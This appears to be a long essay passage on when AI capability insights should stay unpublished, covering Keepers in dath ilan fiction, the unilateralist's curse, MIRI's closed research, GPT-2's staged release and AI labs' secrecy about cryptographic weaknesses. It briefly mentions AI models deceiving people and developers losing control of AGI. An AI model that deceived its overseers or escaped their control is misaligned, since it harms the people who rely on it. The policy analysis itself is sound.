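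A Legislator could be in the position Vellam was in before he noticed the trade routes. The danger of AGI would explain the slow computers, the surveillance and the missing history, so she might stop looking for other reasons. She could satisfy herself that the argument about AGI was sound and still be wrong about why the Keepers wanted this power.

In Brennan's version, Keepers swear never to lie, although they may mislead people with true statements. This helps Vellam, who notices that the Keeper keeps criticising his evidence but never says he is wrong. Such an oath would be a valuable check, because an outsider could ask a direct question and learn something from an evasive answer.

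But Yudkowsky's Keepers may not be under the same oath. *Project Lawful* calls the Keeper beside the military "oathsworn" and stresses that Keepers do what they said they would do. That commits them to keeping promises, and a Keeper who had promised to protect a secret might have to lie to protect it.

Vellam also points out that dath ilan rehearses overthrowing the government every year and has never had to do it. The Keeper replies that Governance is doing a very good job, as if she were enjoying a private joke. The record would be the same whether the government never needed overthrowing or had hidden its faults well enough.

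Once the Keeper has confirmed Vellam's suspicions, she tells him that he is now a Keeper. He moved from the cheese factory to the laboratory after his first discovery and joins the order he was investigating after his second, and nobody outside hears about either discovery.

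## When should an AI capability insight stay unpublished?

A researcher on Earth who finds a much cheaper way to train AI systems has no Keepers to take it to. Usually she or her employer decides whether to publish it, show it to a few colleagues or keep it secret. Whether publishing would do more harm than good depends mainly on how soon others would find the method anyway, who could use it, whether it would help people more to prevent harm or to cause it, and how much safety researchers need it.

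### How soon would others find it?

Suppose the method halves the computing power needed to train a model, and a rival laboratory would discover it in exactly six months. If the researcher publishes today, the rival gets the method six months early. The rival's later work may also happen sooner, but by at most six months, because it would otherwise have started the same work six months later. If the rival can't build AGI until a new chip factory opens in three years, getting the method early may hardly change when it builds AGI.

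The researcher's silence therefore delays this rival by six months at most. That could matter a great deal if safety researchers are half a year away from a test that would catch a misaligned system, but very little if nobody uses the time. The six-month limit applies only to this rival. If the rival also keeps the method secret, a third laboratory might not find it for years unless the researcher publishes.

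Nobody knows in advance when the rival will rediscover the method, so it is more realistic to assume that it will take six months on average. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this kind of uncertainty for the release of whole AI models, and the same arithmetic works for a training method. If the rival has the same chance of succeeding each month until it does, the chance that it still lacks the method after *t* years is e^(−2*t*), which is about 37% after six months, 14% after a year and 2% after two years.

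Secrecy can also delay safety researchers more than a rival. Suppose a university safety group would take two years on average to find the same method. After one year of secrecy, the rival would have an 86% chance of having found it and the safety group only 39%. Publishing would raise the rival's chance by 14 percentage points and the safety group's by 61. But Commey points out that the method's usefulness to each group also matters. If it is five times as useful to the rival as to the safety group, the rival's expected gain from publication is slightly larger, at 0.68 against 0.61.

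Deciding whether to publish an insight requires an estimate of how soon others would discover it, and people disagree about that even for discoveries from the 1940s. In *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader compared two breakthroughs at Bell Labs. Several groups were working on something like the transistor, and its inventors worried that a university would beat them to it. Claude Shannon's information theory, which showed that any kind of message can be measured in bits, answered a question that few others had considered. Another reader doubted that Shannon had sped up practical computing much, since engineers had only just built the machines that needed his ideas and would soon have worked out something similar.

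A researcher who has solved a problem that everyone in the field is working on will probably achieve little by keeping quiet, because others are likely to find the solution soon, as they did with the transistor. Keeping quiet could delay others by years if she has instead noticed a problem they don't know exists.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that a researcher deciding whether to publish should consider the chance that somebody dangerous will make the discovery independently, but not the chance that another researcher will soon publish it. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

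Suppose ten laboratories have each found the same method, and each expects another to publish it within six months. Each can truthfully say that its own silence would achieve little, so all ten feel free to publish. If all ten kept quiet, the method might stay unpublished for years. However, a laboratory that can't influence the other nine would give up the credit for its discovery by keeping quiet, and would expect to delay publication by six months at most.

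### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Scholars of international relations use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy attacking is compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply it to a piece of knowledge and ask whether publishing that knowledge would help attackers or defenders more.

Among attackers, publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Who these people are depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight helps strong laboratories that narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled people, and a finished model helps those who can't afford to train one. A researcher worried about reckless AGI developers therefore can't rely on withholding only her code, because a laboratory just behind the leaders can write its own once it knows the idea.

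Publishing a danger helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, if more people then work on it, and if a solution exists that is easy enough to spread. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Somebody who finds a flaw in a program often tells the maker, waits about a month and then publishes. The maker can write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so they learn less from publication than it seems.

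People who favoured openness in AI borrowed this reasoning, for example when OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe think the reasoning is a poor guide for AI, because AI misuse often exploits how people live rather than a mistake in code. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that. A program that detected fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

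The software rules also fail for physical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Defenders gain even less from publication about nuclear weapons, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone design a better bunker.

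Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication increases misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They don't weigh this against the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth or outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing.

They also deal mainly with deliberate misuse, while the main fear about AGI is that a developer will lose control of it. An appendix extends the framework to accidents by putting a negligent developer in the attacker's place. In that case, somebody can fix the technology itself, ideally before publication. For AGI, the fix would be a reliable alignment method. Without one, a new capability insight would bring careless developers closer to AGI and give careful ones no way to protect themselves from what the careless ones build.

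In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) considers dangers that have no defence. If somebody could cheaply make a large black hole on Earth, he writes, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to the recipe. He finds that example implausible but worries about self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. He considered taking his own book on neural networks offline, though the idea struck him as short-sighted.

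Later work has tested parts of the framework. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers about AI agents that attack computer systems. In 31, the researchers acknowledged that their work could have both good and bad uses. Only 8 of the 54 included a concrete countermeasure, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI. Of the 27 papers with released code or prompts, 4 included one. Other people may have built defences after reading these papers, which the review would not have picked up. But if researchers justify publication by its value to defenders, it is reasonable to ask what defenders should do, and most of these papers don't include an answer.

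Commey turned two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors into equations and compared four ways of releasing an AI model under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18% of them. That share rose to 32% with a wider range of assumptions and fell to 8% with a narrower one. The framework is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for giving general answers.

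His equations also show when a compromise fails. A developer might give trusted defenders early access so that they can prepare. If defenders need two years on average to put protections in place and attackers need only three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would work only 11.1% of the time.

### When any of twenty groups can publish

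Several groups often have the same insight, and any of them can release it without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

Suppose 20 groups know of an insight that would do more harm than good if it got out, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With five groups it would be 23%. Because one release is enough, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. Similarly, many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released some, thinking a few could do little harm.

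The calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If they all read the same papers and believe the same bad argument, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release falls towards 5%. Real groups are probably somewhere in between.

Letting any group veto publication would instead suppress too many harmless insights. If each of the 20 groups independently had a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless insight for a dangerous one, together they would block 64% of harmless insights.

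The groups could talk to each other before deciding, but Bostrom and colleagues note that a group may not know who else has the insight, and that telling others may be the act in dispute. A group can also become more cautious on its own by considering what it would mean if no other group favoured publishing, since its decision makes a difference only if nobody else publishes.

A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, extends this argument. If only one group is willing to publish an insight, the others have probably seen a problem that it missed, so it should stay silent. But if every group reasons this way and stays silent whatever it thinks of the insight, their silence is no longer evidence of danger, and each group may as well trust its own judgement. The post's solution is for each group that favours publication to publish only some of the time. In its example, there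 are 15 groups, each right 75% of the time, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly staying silent. Each group that favours publication should then publish with a probability of about 15%.

The table gives the results of this rule and three others for the same 15 groups, again assuming independent mistakes.

| How the groups decide | A harmful insight gets out | A beneficial insight stays secret |
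|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgement | 99% | Almost never |
| Each group in favour publishes with a 15% chance | 43% | 18% |
| One group decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can manage the reasoning the second rule requires, although the LessWrong post cites evidence that companies bidding in US federal auctions make a similar adjustment. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the third rule with a deliberately silly example, letting the tallest person decide. This would remove the tendency to publish too much, but everyone would have to live with one person's mistakes.

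A central authority like the Keepers also decides for everybody, but presumably with better judgement than the tallest person. In this example it would have to be right more than 98% of the time to beat the vote. But all 15 groups have to know about the insight before they can vote on it, whereas an authority can keep it among a few people. Dath ilan's counterpart of Szilard could take her idea for nuclear weapons to one body she trusted. For a majority vote, she would have had to find and inform everybody else who might have had the idea.

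Bostrom and colleagues also propose a vote that needs no communication. A group imagines how everyone able to publish would vote, and goes ahead only if it expects a majority in favour. But this electorate is probably biased, because people who thought a line of research was too dangerous may never have pursued it, and so wouldn't have the insight or a vote. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether to include these people, or everyone the decision would affect.

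One objection to all these remedies is that people who defied their peers have often done good, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that some extra boldness was useful. Scientists today already win prizes for being first, so they need little further encouragement to publish.

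### Alignment research that also speeds up AI

The decision is harder when safety researchers need the insight too. Interpretability researchers, for example, study what happens inside neural networks. Understanding a model better might help them catch it deceiving people, but they might also see how to make it more capable.

In 2024 a LessWrong contributor urged people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI almost entirely. The contributor argued that alignment is harder than building a superintelligence, and that far more people with far more money are working on building one. On this view, a discovery that helps both groups equally doesn't make the world safer, because safety depends on alignment researchers finishing first. They should therefore publish only what helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

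The writer also rejected the excuse that an idea is already public. Most people don't concentrate on the ideas that would help them most, so drawing attention to a known idea can still speed them up. The writer would have preferred researchers to share their work privately with people they trust, but advised them to keep it to themselves because no good system for private sharing existed.

Several readers answered that this overestimates how useful an alignment researcher's ideas are to anyone else. One wrote that AI developers already have more ideas than they can test and ignore most of them until somebody shows that they work. Another estimated that more than ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups were equally able and every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster. If safety researchers stopped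 publishing, safety research might slow down by half.

The estimate fails if safety researchers sometimes find things that are unusually valuable to developers. A third reader cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique helped OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a product useful to almost everybody. The reader who made the estimate doubted that this example showed much, but a single discovery of that kind could outweigh many harmless papers.

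Separating kinds of alignment research may help. One reader argued that making today's models follow instructions mostly helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, because companies earn money from obedient models and don't pay for the risk of extinction. The original writer was less worried about research into which goals an AI system should have than about research into how to instil them, and counted decision theory among the safer topics. Dath ilan's authorities similarly publicise decision theory and hide AI.

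In a separate discussion, another reader suggested withholding some alignment work that doesn't help capabilities. A large company might mistake a partial solution for a complete one and go ahead with a system it would otherwise have delayed. Someone replied that the researcher can publish the method along with its flaws. But a company that doesn't believe in the remaining danger will probably ignore that warning.

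### Is alignment a field or a project?

Much of this disagreement is about whether alignment is more like a scientific field, where many strangers build on each other's work, or an engineering project that one team can finish in secret.

The alignment researcher and blogger Beren defended the first view in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). He had often heard colleagues describe ideas as too dangerous to share, and later learned that the ideas had been published years earlier and had never worked very well. Because his colleagues kept the ideas secret, nobody could tell them this. Claiming to have a dangerous idea also makes a person look brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show that the claim is exaggerated. A leader can use the same claim to avoid explaining a decision.

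Beren doubts that a circle of trusted insiders would solve this. They would soon have too many ideas to review, and most future discoveries will probably come from people who aren't yet in the circle. If only the machine learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to read about later advances, he argues, almost everyone who has since contributed would have been shut out.

He would withhold an idea only if there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper does, works on real systems at scale, isn't already known and has no use for safety. A trick that made training a hundred times faster should generally stay secret. These conditions would prevent most false alarms, but they are very permissive. To show that a method works at scale, somebody has to build the more capable system first. The last condition could also let a researcher publish a huge advance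 in capabilities because it had some small use for safety.

A LessWrong commenter argued that a project to solve alignment has to be at least partly closed, because some of the insights behind a solution will also help people build AGI unsafely. The commenter said that a field tries to learn everything about its subject, while a solution to alignment needs only the facts that are useful for it, and that small groups have built large, difficult projects such as compilers and game engines. Another commenter replied that calling such insights "trade secrets" might persuade people who would otherwise dismiss the idea of dangerous knowledge.

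The comparison with compilers leaves out that compiler developers find mistakes by running the compiler, seeing it fail and trying again. If AGI developers may not get a second attempt, they have to find the worst mistakes beforehand, and a closed team has fewer people looking for them.

Publishing work doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it, though. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten published alignment papers in a pilot study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Ten papers are a small sample, and researchers may criticise each other's work in ways the papers don't mention. But if outsiders rarely check published work, secrecy prevents less criticism than Beren's argument suggests. It would still stop newcomers from learning what others have found.

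### Rules for withholding research

Recent proposals mostly fall between full publication and silence. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants supported sharing general findings about AI risks widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks, since fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to hide them. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers who believe they have built a conscious system should generally not publish the full technical details, because others might copy the system and mistreat it.

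These proposals leave open who decides what to withhold. Navaie offers the most detailed procedure. Under it, researchers could publish everything, remove the dangerous parts, share them only with vetted outsiders, or announce that they are delaying release and explain why. Each restriction would need a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. The committee would have to record who could misuse the work and how, how much harm this might do, whether a milder restriction would be enough, and when to review the decision.

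The committee members would then sign a public log entry stating what kind of material they had withheld. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a new committee, at least half of whose members had not worked on the case before, would hear the challenge. Withheld research would therefore be a shallow secret, unlike AGI in dath ilan, because outsiders would know that something had been withheld.

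Navaie thinks such a log entry can let others check a decision to withhold something without defeating the decision's purpose. That is plausible for a list of attack instructions, but less so for a capability insight. If a leading laboratory logged that it was withholding a new training method, its rivals would learn that a better method existed and might start looking for it. An entry vague enough to avoid this would be hard to challenge.

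Separate committees also wouldn't remove the unilateralist's curse. If 20 groups had the same insight and each committee had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving its release, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one would approve it. The log might help if it were specific enough for another group to recognise its own discovery, because the two committees could then talk before either decided.

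## What happened when AI groups kept secrets?

Navaie's committees and public logs are still only a proposal. In practice, whoever runs the forum, institute or company has usually decided what to keep secret.

### A deleted post

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued in a post that a mostly benevolent future AI would want to have come into existence sooner, so it might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Anyone who read the argument would be open to the threat. Roko meant this as a reason not to build that kind of AI. Readers called the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills people who look at it.

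Few readers accepted Roko's argument. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, commenters objected that once the AI existed it couldn't change the past, so torturing people would waste its resources. Yudkowsky didn't accept it either, but he called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. Roko had mentioned somebody having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky worried that a repaired version of the argument might work. The argument would supposedly harm the people who heard it, and Yudkowsky later wanted to reserve the word "infohazard" for information hazards of that kind.

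The ban made the argument famous. Other websites wrote about it because it was forbidden, and many people assumed that LessWrong had banned it because its members believed the argument. The members couldn't easily correct this, since they weren't allowed to discuss it there. In 2014 *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and Yudkowsky admitted the same year that he had behaved very foolishly.

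He had loudly tried to suppress something people had already read. Quiet suppression may work better. As one LessWrong reader pointed out, nobody hears about censorship that succeeds, so we can't judge from a few famous failures how often it fails.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an alignment research nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. In MIRI's *2018 update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that the institute would keep most results private unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

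MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about alignment with precise ones, and Soares couldn't predict whether success would also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by computing upper and lower bounds for an answer. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but not faster, so Soares thought MIRI should share its results widely if they turned out like that. Probability theory isn't enough by itself to recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop the systems that can. A result of that kind might lead to more capable AI five or ten years later. Because MIRI couldn't rule this out in advance, Soares favoured long delays before publishing.

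He also thought that the fear of publishing something dangerous was hindering research. MIRI's staff reported shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everybody knew that nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before making it public. The evidence for this benefit was the impressions of researchers who knew the purpose of the closed retreats.

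Some of Soares's reasons had nothing to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he doubted outsiders would get much from them. He compared MIRI's work to the journals of Michael Faraday, whose discoveries about electricity became far more useful once James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. One reader, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, found the policy sensible simply because it would help people concentrate.

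Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers. MIRI would also get less feedback from outsiders, and donors would have less information about its work. He called these drawbacks substantial but still expected the policy to speed up research overall. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), if only because it would produce data on what happens when an AI group stops publishing.

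Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about, begun in 2017. It quoted Soares as saying the work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Secrecy may not have caused MIRI's research to fail. Alignment is hard, and the research might have failed just as thoroughly in public. But outside critics might have spotted a dead end sooner, and other researchers can't learn which approaches to avoid from a bare announcement that secret research has failed.

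Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, described a drawback that Soares hadn't listed. She wrote in 2021 that she and her colleagues had been told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Soares's defence of closed research depended on colleagues talking freely among themselves. Both accounts can be true, since Taylor left more than a year before the announcement and practices may have differed between projects. But if Taylor's is right, some researchers lost the internal criticism that was supposed to make up for the lack of outside readers.

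Yudkowsky still favored secrecy after the disappointing results. In the September 2021 discussion in which he described a world with one hidden computing base, he said he had a few ideas he could test with machine learning. Testing them would take fairly large closed projects full of trustworthy people, which he didn't think anyone could run at the time. He wanted to create the ability to run them because a group would probably need it to take advantage of any lucky breakthrough. He expected the leading group to be only three months to two years ahead, so one leak could erase its entire lead.

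### GPT-2 and Conjecture

OpenAI delayed releasing a model instead of keeping it secret permanently. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a system that continued any text it was given, and published a paper on how it worked. At first it released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

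By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Among its outside partners, researchers at Cornell University found that readers considered the full model's articles only slightly more credible than those of the version released in August. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. So people could abuse the model, but OpenAI hadn't caught anybody doing it on a large scale. Perhaps it had overestimated the danger, or nine months was too short for misuse to become visible.

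OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as planned, but before it had finished, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy in August 2019. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in computing. Because OpenAI had published the idea behind the model, withholding the finished version stopped only people who lacked the money or the skill to train one themselves.

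Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it, but he decided not to after talking to OpenAI's staff. He still didn't think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he wanted to help establish a habit of caution before somebody built a model that was. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend roughly this reasoning, although one person could achieve little by withholding a copy when others, like the Brown graduates, released theirs.

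In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London, which published its internal policy on hazardous information that July. The policy has three levels: secret information is for particular individuals, private information is for a defined group, and public information is for anyone. These levels let a company share routine work widely among its staff while restricting a dangerous idea to a handful of people. Publishing the policy also made Conjecture's secrets shallow, meaning that outsiders could know the company kept secrets without knowing what they were.

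### What the large laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The technical report it released with GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

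Other labs have emphasised one reason or the other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, mainly to protect its competitive position.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps a training method secret for safety or for profit, because a method that would help a reckless developer would also help a competitor. Anthropic may sincerely fear a race, but it would have a commercial reason to keep its methods secret either way. Refusing to sell a dangerous capability is better evidence of a safety motive than secrecy about training methods, because the refusal reduces the company's income.

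In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, and that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity functions. Some customers would presumably have paid for those functions, so withholding them is more convincing as a safety measure than silence about how OpenAI trained the model. Safety and commercial motives still overlap here. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and had to reassure governments as well as investors.

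A company concerned only with safety would probably also tell careful competitors and independent safety researchers more than everyone else. The laboratories have sometimes done this with dangers they discover, but they have much less reason to do it with a cheaper way to train a model.

### Google's sealed proof

In 2026 Google tried to prove that it had a new method for quantum computers while keeping the method secret. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. A large enough one could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much of the traffic on the web. No such machine exists yet, but defenders need to know how large the machine would have to be so that they can replace this cryptography in time.

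Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to make a central part of the attack ten times more efficient. He describes what followed in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He had published similar improvements before, but this time people objected that if quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies wouldn't have switched to new cryptography yet, and the details might help attackers more than defenders.

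Google's compromise was a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that you have a solution without showing it to them. A program simulated Google's secret circuit (its list of quantum operations), checked that it gave correct answers, and counted the resources it used. The proof let anyone confirm that a circuit had passed. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that an attack could need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. They had consulted the US government and urged other teams to copy their approach.

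In April the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that Google's checker accepted, as described in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the checker could be made to confirm an attack that used none of the logical operations the attack would need. Google's claim was true, but for a few weeks its proof was weaker evidence than it seemed, because someone with no method could have produced one too. Google then fixed the bugs.

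The secret lasted two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published circuits that needed similar resources and improved on one of Google's figures. He had worked out the main idea from papers that Gidney's team had already published, including one that explained a more efficient way to multiply. That paper came out about four months before Google's announcement, but apparently nobody used it to build the attack until Google revealed that such an attack was possible.

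Gidney now thinks Google should have published the method instead of announcing that it had a secret. He argues that an announcement attracts people to the problem, and that quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number working on it a hundredfold. He adds that a solution is easier to find once people know it exists, and that criminals or spies learn from the announcement whom to threaten. These are all reasons not to announce a secret, and the case for publishing the details rests only on the secret being weak. Gidney had kept his method secret for most of a year before the announcement, and saying nothing might have protected it for longer, though defenders would have been left with an estimate twenty times too high.

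### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Anthropic has published some attacks in full. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Anthropic's researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing the details put none at risk.

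Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses that did affect systems in use, and the news came out in pieces. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It had first shown the result to outside cryptographers and the US government. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to those same post-quantum standards, because AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it wasn't clear whether the NSA meant the lattice result or something else.

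On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned other algorithms "currently in use", and that it posed no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he refused to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA.

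On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They confirmed that these were the discoveries the NSA had mentioned, and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice result and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards.

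The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are strengthening safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both will finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

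Partial secrecy is easier to justify here than in most cases, because defenders can protect themselves without understanding the weakness. They only have to install the existing replacement sooner. The companies could therefore give defenders the useful part of the discovery and keep the rest from attackers. Defenders would have no such replacement if the discovery were a capability insight that brought AGI closer.

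The secrecy still caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Rumours spread that AI was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Bitcoin plunged, and an American official said that nobody had to hoard food. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, added to the alarm by writing that his company had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give the details.

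It might not have been possible to keep the news quiet until the companies were ready. Before Anthropic's announcement, employees posted vague hints on social media and researchers said they had seen findings, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. Dath ilan's Keepers would have had to prevent all of those posts.

The methods may not stay secret for long. Rivals now know that the weaknesses exist, that AI models can find them and that the post-quantum standards don't share them, which narrows the search considerably. The companies seem to expect others to find the methods, since they warned that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. Moving to new cryptography will protect only messages sent after the move, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to read later. The safety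 of that material depends on how long the methods stay secret and whether anyone can ever turn them into a practical attack.

### Can outsiders tell whether there is a secret?

A common objection to secret research is that outsiders can't tell a group with a dangerous insight from a group with none. Critics made this complaint about MIRI. Outsiders couldn't check its work because it was supposedly dangerous, and to them MIRI seemed to be producing nothing.

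One defender replied that donors could treat such researchers as universities treat tenured professors. They would fund the research because of the person's published work, without believing or obeying conclusions that rested on hidden work. This would allow some secret research without giving the researchers authority over other people. Donors still wouldn't know whether the research was going well, though, and MIRI's donors had to rely on its leaders to admit that it wasn't. The critic accepted the idea of tenure but thought that, without evidence, outsiders should put the chance that any particular researcher had the secret of AGI at almost zero, because many people in AI hint at such secrets and nearly all of them must be wrong.

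A group can provide evidence by demonstrating what its method does, letting an independent expert examine it, or doing equally impressive work in public. How well a demonstration works depends on the discovery. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could verify the attack on a weakened version of HAWK by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovered the keys. A group could also prove that it had such an attack without sharing the code, by forging a signature on a message that a sceptic chose. The AES result only makes an impractical attack somewhat faster, so there is no equally simple test. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

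The public has no demonstration of the December findings and has to rely on people who have seen more. There are good reasons to believe the statement is based on something real. Two competing companies reported weaknesses, British and American officials vouched for the discovery, and both companies are rushing to make an expensive change to their own systems. These sources aren't fully independent, because the companies agreed with the US government on what to disclose and Britain heard about the discovery from the Americans.

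It is much harder to judge how serious the weaknesses are. On 3 December, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London listed three possible explanations. Somebody might have found an attack that runs on ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. An efficient attack of the first kind would be fairly serious, but he saw nothing public that made any one of the three more likely than the others. Two days later, the companies referred to the underlying mathematics, which made error correction an unlikely explanation but didn't show whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Britain's agency, which presumably knows the answer, has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, while the two companies are aiming for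 2027.

A laboratory could prove it had a capability insight by showing a more capable model, but every competitor would then learn that such a model was possible. A risk argument cannot be demonstrated this way, because nobody can judge whether it is sound without hearing it. A group that wanted to keep its argument secret could at most show it to reviewers the public already trusted and ask everyone else to accept the reviewers' word.

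## Does warning people about AGI increase the danger?

Some people who hear the argument that AGI is dangerous might respond by building it. Dath ilan's authorities avoid this by telling almost nobody. A few alignment researchers on Earth also think silence would be safer, though they can't impose it on anyone else.

### From a warning to a builder

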